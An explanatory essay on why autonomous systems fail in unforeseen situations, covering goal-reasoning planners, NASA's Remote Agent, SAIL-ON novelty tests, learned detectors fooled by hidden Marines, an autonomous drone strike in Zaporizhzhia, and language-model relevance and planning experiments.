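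ARTUE's rules, which its developers called principles, state which goal to adopt in which circumstances and how important that goal is. For example, if there are signs of a storm, the goal is to shelter the ship. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, wrote that ARTUE "cannot respond to novel situations", meaning situations that its designers had not anticipated and written rules for.

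Powell and colleagues therefore built a version of ARTUE that could ask an expert which goal to pursue. After several similar answers, it proposed a general rule for the expert to confirm. It was trained for 30 trials in each scenario, and reached about 90% of the original ARTUE's performance after five trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in SubHunt and 11.2 in Iceberg.

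The expert in these tests was another program, which always had the right goal and corrected the learner's mistakes after each trial. When the researchers removed the corrections, the learner sometimes failed catastrophically because it never corrected a wrong assumption from early in its training. Asking for help is a sensible way to handle a new situation, and people under mission command do it too. But a machine that has lost its radio link can't ask for help, and that is when it most needs to choose its own goals.

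### Goals or costs?

Paredes and Ruml question whether a machine needs a separate component for choosing goals. They suggest giving it a good planner and a list of costs, so that suitable goals emerge as it plans to keep the total cost low. Their planner uses hindsight optimisation. It generates many versions of the world that fit its information, finds the lowest-cost plan in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost.

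Suppose the bridge road takes 10 minutes if the bridge is intact and 30 if it is down, because the truck has to turn back and go round. The hill road always takes 14. If the bridge is down in three of ten imagined worlds, the bridge road takes an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes, so the planner chooses the hill road. If the bridge is down in only one of the ten, the average falls to 12 minutes and the planner chooses the bridge road.

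McKenney and Ruml tested the idea in a simplified naval game, in which one warship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 for moving the warship, 40 for losing it and 80 for losing a cargo ship. In 200 random worlds, the planner had a lower average penalty than ships that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or rushed to the site of the latest attack. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The planner began to patrol without being told to, because patrolling kept the expected losses down.

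This is closer to mission command than ARTUE's rules are. The costs express the operation's purpose, which is to keep the cargo ships afloat, and leave the method to the machine. The planner coped even when its model of how submarines choose targets was partly wrong. However, its warship operated on a grid of 49 squares with unlimited time to plan, and the authors didn't test it against ARTUE.

Cost-based planning also changes what designers must anticipate. The planner can account for a submarine in any square because its designers included submarines in its model. It can't account for mines, or for a cargo ship that the enemy has captured and now uses as bait. In that last case, the list of costs would make the warship protect an enemy vessel.

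NRL's own researchers have accepted part of the criticism. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) write that the weaknesses of their earlier systems included ignoring costs when judging how useful a goal was and reacting by picking one goal at a time.

### Simulated air combat

The laboratory's most impressive scores come from a program that flew simulated wingmen in fights between teams of four aircraft, at ranges that could reach 100 kilometres or more. The program had a set of weighted "desires", such as staying safe and disrupting enemy movements, and picked the plan it predicted would best satisfy those relevant to its current goal. Aha reports that it won 165 and lost five of 200 fights against RIPR, a program that former fighter pilots had helped to design.

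Goal reasoning accounts for less of this margin than the score suggests. The program won 127 fights and lost 50 against a version of itself with every tested component simplified. The simplified version was therefore a much tougher opponent than RIPR, so something outside those components must explain much of the win over RIPR. The program also predicted the results of its plans with the same simulator that ran the fights, so its predictions would probably be worse in a real fight.

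During these fights, the program checked for seven kinds of discrepancy. Most were specific dangers or opportunities, such as an incoming missile or low fuel, but one was any departure from the plan's predictions. This general check led to new goals more often than any other, so a machine can sometimes detect that something has gone wrong without a description of the particular problem.

### Remote Agent and the silent deadlock

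In May 1999, NASA let Remote Agent, a program with a similar design, control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Operators gave the program goals instead of detailed lists of commands. One component made plans and another carried them out. A third, Livingstone, inferred the state of the hardware by comparing the commands and sensor readings with models of how the spacecraft's parts behave. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, when something went wrong, the program first tried a quick fix, such as switching a camera off and on again. If that failed, it made a new plan, and if the problem was too serious, it stopped and waited for help from Earth.

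*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes an in-flight experiment that began on the morning of 17 May. Remote Agent planned to switch off the camera after photographing asteroids for navigation, but the team had made the switch appear stuck. The program detected that its plan had failed and generated another that left the camera on.

At about seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the program's reports looked normal apart from the stalled plan. Two of the concurrent threads carrying out the plan were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard that would have kept one thread from interrupting the other at the wrong moment. The fault depended on split-second timing and had never appeared on the ground,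 despite thousands of chances. NASA researchers had, however, found an error of exactly the same form two years earlier.

The team stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives. They quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because there was no time to test it properly. Instead, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight. They ran it on the Friday with the faulty code still in place, since the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time. That run met the remaining objectives.

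The deadlock was an ordinary bug and is weak evidence about brittleness, but it matters to anyone who wants a machine to supervise itself. It stopped the component that was supposed to detect when the plan wasn't progressing. People noticed instead, and they could shut the program down with a single command because the designers had put that control outside it.

A second surprise, on the Friday, is better evidence about unforeseen events because nobody had staged it. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. But the experiment did not cover this kind of fault, and the program ended up with a false record of the spacecraft's condition. It detected the problem and responded cautiously even though its explanation was wrong. Luckily, the false record did no harm.

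Preparation for the flight had also exposed some brittleness in the planner. Its tests assumed that the spacecraft would always turn in 20 minutes or less, but real turns could take over an hour. Longer turns left less slack in the schedule, and the planner sometimes searched until its time ran out. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid most of these cases, and calculated that the planner would then fail at only about 0.5% of possible starting times.

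Nayak and colleagues believed that the experiment had made NASA more willing to fly highly autonomous systems. Ron Garret, who had worked on the software, disagreed. In *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), he called the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

### Surprises from somebody else

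ARTUE's developers wrote both its rules and the events it had to handle, and Remote Agent's team chose nearly all the failures it faced. A fairer test would have other people choose the surprises and keep them secret, as DARPA's SAIL-ON programme did from 2019. Some teams built agents, while others devised novelties in settings such as Monopoly, a Minecraft-like world and a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Some agents relied on planners with hand-written models and others mainly on learning.

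An agent played a long series of games, at first under the familiar rules. Then, at a point the agent didn't know, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the series, such as an altered die or a rearranged Monopoly board. An agent got credit for detection if it reported a change only after one had occurred, and the evaluators also counted how many games it needed to do so. They measured performance separately, by comparing the agent's results after the change with those of a standard agent. In some series they told the agent when the change had occurred, which helped to separate failures to notice from failures to adapt.

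SAIL-ON's design deals with the main weakness of the ARTUE experiments. An agent's builders don't know what the surprise will be, so they can't give the agent a rule for that particular surprise. The penalty for early alarms also stops an agent from passing by treating everything as suspicious.

This is still an easier test than the lieutenant's. The agents' builders knew that some novelty was coming, and an agent that played many games after a change could learn from its losses. A game also has a score, so if an agent that usually wins at Monopoly starts to lose, something has probably changed, even if the agent cannot identify what. The truck that unloads at the empty outpost gets no such signal, because unloading there counts as success by its own measure.

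### How much intent can commanders delegate?

The evidence above largely supports the criticism that these machines check only what someone told them to check and explain what they find only by causes that someone listed. Even so, a few general expectations and a safe fallback may be enough for a limited job.

The truck's designers could require someone at the outpost to acknowledge each delivery, and have the truck return with its cargo if nobody does. This one rule would work whether the garrison had moved, fled or died, and the truck wouldn't need to determine which. The Recourse checks on TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots worked in much the same way. Someone still has to think of requiring an acknowledgement, but that takes much less foresight than listing everything that can happen to a garrison. The rule would fail if enemy soldiers acknowledged the delivery.

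Such a rule also needs a safe fallback. Deep Space 1 could drift for days while engineers on Earth worked out what was wrong, and a truck can usually turn round. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the lost-link drone's fallback was itself the mistake. The lieutenant had no safe default either, because staying at the bridge would have left the column unprotected at the ford.

CSIS wants mission command built into the software of uncrewed wingmen, so that pilots can delegate tasks and the drones can respond to changes within the limits of the mission. Without that ability, it argues, the drones would overload the pilots directing them and so make missions brittle. But in its own example of a sudden change of mission, a command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. People there redirect the drones, which do not have to recognize for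 themselves that they need a new goal.

The test pilot Search argued in September 2026 that the Air Force should judge delegation by how hard a task is for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot barely has to think, but an agent may begin cutting across the area to cover more ground. To help operators judge such surprises, Search proposes a manual of measured probabilities for how an agent behaves under given conditions. The manual would be valuable for conditions that testers have tried, but it couldn't include probabilities for situations that nobody has thought to test.

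A month later, the former Ranger platoon leader Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argued against letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software might have prevented this by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions. He would still leave the decision to a person, because he thinks more data or computing power wouldn't be enough to judge intent among civilians and hidden fighters.

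The incident is hard to use as evidence for human judgement, since human judgement failed. It fits quite well with a narrower division of labour, in which machines detect mismatches and people decide what the mismatches mean and what to do about them. ARTUE and Remote Agent were also most dependable when detecting departures from a plan, and weakest when they needed an explanation or a goal that nobody had supplied.

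This arrangement needs a person who can be reached and has time to answer. Search expects that a pilot flying at full speed towards an enemy fighter may be able to send a drone only one command every five minutes. At 900 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 75 kilometres in that time, and its own software must handle anything it meets on the way.

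## Do learned systems and language models escape the problem?

The software that flies a drone between commands can be learned instead of written by hand as rules. But learned systems are brittle too, so hand-written rules can't be the only cause of brittleness. Language models are a harder case, because they have learned much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's builders tried to enter by hand. They can also pick the relevant facts out of a short list, but there is much less evidence that they notice when something outside the list matters.

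### How a trained network fails

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by multiplying and adding, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels people gave the training examples. The same arithmetic also produces an output for inputs unlike those examples, even though training doesn't test the network on them.

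Take a made-up person detector that uses two measurements, each between 0 and 1: how upright an object is (u) and how much it moves like someone walking (w). After training on pictures of people walking about and pictures of empty streets, it might calculate

score = 3u + 4w − 4

and turn the score into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A walking soldier has u = 1 and w = 1, which gives a score of 3 and a 95% probability that a person is present. A soldier who shuffles along under a box has u = 0 and w = 0. The score is −4 and the probability is 2%, so the detector is 98% confident that nobody is there.

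Everyone in the training pictures was upright and walking, so "person" and "upright thing that walks" fit them equally well. The designers wanted to detect people, but their detector responds to upright things that walk. In a real network, training also determines what the network measures, so the designers may not know that detection depends on people being upright.

A hand-written rule, "if it is upright and walks, report a person", would miss the same soldier. But a missing rule is sometimes easier to detect. MYCIN rejected the newly discovered Legionnaires' bacterium because the name wasn't in its vocabulary, whereas an image network accepts any grid of pixels. Engineers can add a check for inputs that differ from the training data. But every new image differs somehow, so the check has to distinguish a harmless change of background from a soldier in a box, which is a version of the relevance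 problem.

An engineer can repair a rule-based system by adding a rule about boxes, and can read that rule afterwards. To repair a network, the engineer collects pictures of soldiers in boxes and retrains it, which may also change its output for other pictures.

Learned systems can fail without anyone trying to fool them. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a sceptical article that Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers published in summer 2025, cites a breast cancer detector that was 93% accurate at one hospital and 70% accurate at another. Its error rate more than quadrupled, from 7% to 30%, although it still got most cases right. The hospitals differed in things like lighting and photographic procedures. This was a milder failure than MYCIN's advice on cholera, but it was harder to spot, because a second hospital hardly seems like an unforeseen situation.

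An opponent can make the failures much worse. Browne and colleagues describe an image recogniser that identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign with over 90% confidence after researchers put small stickers on the sign. They also cite KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but lost more than 97% of games to opponents using a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses.

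KataGo's failures count against the view that brittleness comes from missing common sense. Go is a closed domain with fixed rules and a fully visible board, so KataGo needed no everyday knowledge and had complete information about the position. It still played badly in positions unlike those it had learned to handle.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known military example is a test that the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA wanted a robot that could detect people approaching a squad in a city. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch it without being detected.

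All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. The story comes from DARPA's Phil Root, who was managing Squad X, the programme behind the machine, when DARPA described the programme's first experiment in 2018.

The test is old, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. The system also had only six days of data from one group of Marines, and those Marines had seen the machine at work. The test still clearly shows that a learned system can have the same kind of gap as a set of rules.

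It also supports the common-sense explanation better than most military examples do, because the missing facts can be named: cardboard boxes don't cross a street by themselves, and fir trees don't walk. A sentry who knew this and saw the box move would have looked underneath. But a much cruder machine might have done as well as the sentry. A hand-written rule to sound an alarm whenever anything large came closer would probably have caught all eight Marines, but with false alarms for every passing dog and car.

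Air forces have little data on real air combat, which makes it hard to remedy this with more varied training data. Browne and colleagues note that the last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Simulators can produce unlimited data, but only about events that their builders put in. Randomly varying the weather and the enemy's tactics helps a system handle new combinations of these events, but it would have produced somersaulting Marines only if someone had thought to include somersaults. The designers of a learned system therefore still have to anticipate what it will face, although they do so by choosing examples.

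Browne and colleagues conclude that these problems are closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles. Their examples don't support such a strong claim, because one system's failure on unfamiliar data doesn't show that every later system will also generalise poorly.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Operators had directed the drone to the station. According to Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, its onboard software, trained to recognise propane tanks, then chose the final target. The drone didn't reach a tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian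 AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no person was steering:

- The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- This one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
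- The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each.
- The minicomputer's data was unencrypted. It included terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

All this is fairly strong evidence that no human was controlling the drone at the end. But it comes from one side in the war, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

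The published findings don't establish that the strike was another failure outside the training data. A drone might hit a building because its vision software missed the wall, its stored terrain images were out of date, or it couldn't climb fast enough. Drones with human pilots hit buildings too. People decided to send this drone to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, and that attack could also have killed people nearby if the drone had worked as intended.

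### What language models know

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Such a program could learn common-sense knowledge from writing, even though hardly anyone writes it down, because writers constantly rely on it. Few texts state that cargo stays aboard a moving truck, but many describe trucks that load, drive somewhere and unload. A network predicts such texts better if its weights reflect what normally happens to cargo.

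Today's leading models can say that a footbridge won't carry a loaded supply truck, or that a medicine is no use to a patient who will die before it works. They can also explain what it might mean if a normally busy village is suddenly empty, even though nobody entered these facts one by one.

Researchers can therefore use language models to test whether missing facts explain brittleness, as Lenat thought, or whether programs also need a separate ability to use the facts they have, as Brachman and Levesque argued.

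### A relevance test with ten facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the relevance problem into a written exercise. The model plays a city guide, and the prompt lists ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route.

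The prompt then adds that there is construction on the way, that the path near the café is closed, and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum after the library. This is the best part of the test because it changes which details are relevant. The café was irrelevant at first but now marks a closed path, and the train delays matter now that the visitor needs a train.

Oka tested 12 models and a compressed version of one of them, running each five times. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update.

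| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| The other seven | 0 to 19.0 |

The top four models are closed, meaning their developers don't publish the weights. The open models were all much smaller, with under four billion weights each, so the gap probably has more to do with size than with openness. Some small models also gave the same answer in all five trials, so those trials effectively count as one.

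Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to show substantial ability to answer both this problem and a second one about the meaning of symbols. The scores only weakly support this conclusion for the relevance problem. The grader, ChatGPT 4o, was also one of the models tested, although Oka hid the models' names from it and acknowledges that human experts should check the scores. The prompt also contains no map, so there is no correct route, and a high score means only that the grader rated the answer as sensible.

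The bigger limitation is that the prompt lists only ten facts and says that some of them may not matter. Even R2D1, Dennett's list-making robot, could have checked ten in time. The hard part of the relevance problem is finding a fact that nobody has listed, or realising when to look for one. The models Oka tested are also several generations old. Their successors would probably score higher, but a test this easy couldn't show how much they had improved at the hard part.

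A better test would hide the notice of the closed path among thousands of routine messages and give the model a delivery to complete, without asking it what was relevant. The evaluators could then see whether it changed its route, and ask it afterwards whether the path was closed.

### Language models that guide planners

Engineers can combine a language model with a planner, for example by using the model's everyday knowledge to guide a search through actions that people have defined by hand. Most planners treat "key" as an arbitrary label like "object1", but a language model can suggest that a key might open a door.

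Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, tested this in a simulated household with about 450 objects and more than 14,000 relationships between them. The program works as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, receives a task such as "microwave salmon" and drafts a plan.
2. The planner lists every action whose preconditions currently hold.
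3. The program splits this list into groups of up to 100, and the model picks the most promising action in each group.
4. The model chooses one action from these finalists, with the draft plan as a guide.
5. The planner applies that action's effects to its description of the house, and the process returns to step 2.

The program stops when it reaches the goal, fails irreversibly or has taken 20 actions. The researchers ran each of ten tasks 50 times. The draft plans alone succeeded 29% of the time, the step-by-step search alone 41%, and the two combined 69%. ProgPrompt, an earlier system in which a language model writes its plan as a computer program, succeeded 47% of the time on the same tasks. But ProgPrompt's results date from 2023, before the release of the model that Borro's team used, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

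The researchers then left the television on and the bin, fridge and microwave open, which the model was unlikely to plan for. On the four tasks this affected, the draft plans' success rate fell from 48% to zero, presumably because steps such as opening the fridge were no longer possible. The full program's success rate fell only from 69% to 66%, because it chose each action from a fresh list and so depended much less on the model's assumptions about the house.

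The hand-written part caused some of the remaining failures. When the task was to throw away an apple, the model usually picked up the apple, opened the bin and chose "drop". This was a sensible plan that would probably work in a real kitchen, but the simulation's formal description of the world was too narrow for it. "Drop" only meant that the apple was no longer in the hand, and putting it in the bin required a separate action. The program succeeded in 2% of runs. When the researchers removed "drop" from the available actions, it succeeded every time.

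Another result looks like the relevance problem, because adding true facts made the plans worse. When Borro and colleagues gave the model that drafted the plans a list of every object in the house, overall success fell from 69% to 57%, and success at making toast fell from 100% to 22%. Success recovered when the list also gave the objects' properties, such as whether they could be opened. GPT-4o mini was a cheap model even in 2024, and a stronger one might handle a long list better.

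In a second kind of hybrid, the language model writes the domain description and an ordinary planner uses it. For the supply truck, an engineer could ask a model to list the preconditions of driving to the outpost. The model might include conditions the truck's designers forgot, such as a bridge strong enough for the truck and a passable road on the far side. This could save a lot of work and fill many gaps in the description.

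But once the model has written the description, the planner treats it as complete, just as it would a description written by a person. If the model leaves out sabotage, the planner can't take it into account. The program could query the model again whenever something odd happens, but it would need a way to detect when something is odd.

### Solved, avoided or hidden?

Neural networks avoid the logical frame problem in the form McCarthy and Hayes described, because they don't reason from axioms and so don't need frame axioms. But a model that plans the truck's journey still has to keep track of whether the cargo is still aboard after twenty steps, and no successor-state axiom guarantees that it will.

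The relevance problem is more disputed. Fodor argued that a computer would have to search all its beliefs for every decision. A language model's knowledge is spread across its weights, and it uses many of them at once to calculate the next word, rather than searching its knowledge item by item.

Most language models also have a mechanism, called attention, that selects from the text in front of them. For each word, the network gives every earlier word a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose that, as the model processes "cross the river", three earlier facts score 3 for "the bridge is down", 1 for "the truck is loaded" and 0 for "the mimosa is in bloom". The share for each fact is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all three:

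- Bridge: e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 84%
- Load: 2.7 / 23.8 = 11%
- Mimosa: 1 / 23.8 = 4%

The bridge then contributes most to the next stage of the calculation. A real model does this many times in parallel and across many layers, and a fact that gets a large share in one of these steps may not have affected the answer. But nobody wrote a rule that bridges matter for crossing rivers, and the program doesn't have to recognise a context before it can decide what to consider. This answers Fodor's claim about searching and partly answers Dreyfus's regress of contexts.

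A critic can reply that this hides the problem instead of solving it. The model learned what matters from text by people who had already left out the irrelevant facts. It may therefore do well in situations like those people have written about and badly in others, such as a new kind of jamming that no text describes. The designers of a rule-based system choose the relevant facts openly, in a list of fluents, whereas a language model's selection depends on billions of sentences and on whoever writes the prompt.

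Philosophers made related arguments long before language models. In *Connectionism, Systematicity, and the Frame Problem* (1998), Haselager and Van Rappard examined the claim that neural networks could easily handle the frame problem, which logic-based programs had failed to solve. They doubted that networks could encode and process large amounts of complexly structured information, and concluded that the problem was just as serious for networks. Their doubt about scale now looks wrong, since language models can process long documents and large computer programs.

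Samuels's *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010), which has held up better, defends ordinary computation against the charge that relevance is a special problem for it. Some versions of the charge overestimate how good people are at finding relevant facts. Others describe hard research questions that any theory of thinking has to answer, whether it involves logic or networks. On this view, even if a network picks the right facts, we still need to know how it does so and when it will fail.

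The criticism that language models only hide the frame problem is too harsh when applied to how they handle the text they receive. They select the relevant facts from it, which is largely what people wanted from a solution, and people can't fully explain how they do this themselves. The criticism is much stronger for a machine in the field, because it receives only what its sensors and designers supply. If the truck's camera doesn't point at the riverbank and nobody passes on the scout's message, the model can't take either into account.

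### What is lost in predictability and inspection

The drone flew home to a captured airfield because of one branch in its behaviour tree, and an engineer can find that branch. A network's decision comes from millions or billions of weights. Researchers have tools that reveal part of what these weights do, but nobody can read them as a list of conditions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can fully predict or explain the choices of autonomous AI weapons beforehand, although the laws of war require this. He notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

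Learned weapons can still be partly inspected, however. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. But they could not tell from such a list how, in poor light, the software would classify a particular object, such as a water tank that looks like a propane tank. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that when jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody may be able to verify what it detected, even after the strike.

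Testing can partly replace inspection. If a network passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate holds only if the situations the network meets later are like those in the tests. A thousand more tests with walking Marines would have raised confidence in DARPA's detector without showing whether it could detect a Marine hiding under a box.

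Engineers can also hand-write limits on what a learned system does, including when it loses contact, but those limits can have gaps too. Browne and colleagues report that by late 2024 the Air Force Secretary expected uncrewed wingmen to return to base by default if they lost communications. Under that default, even a wingman flown by a learned system could return to a base that the enemy had captured.
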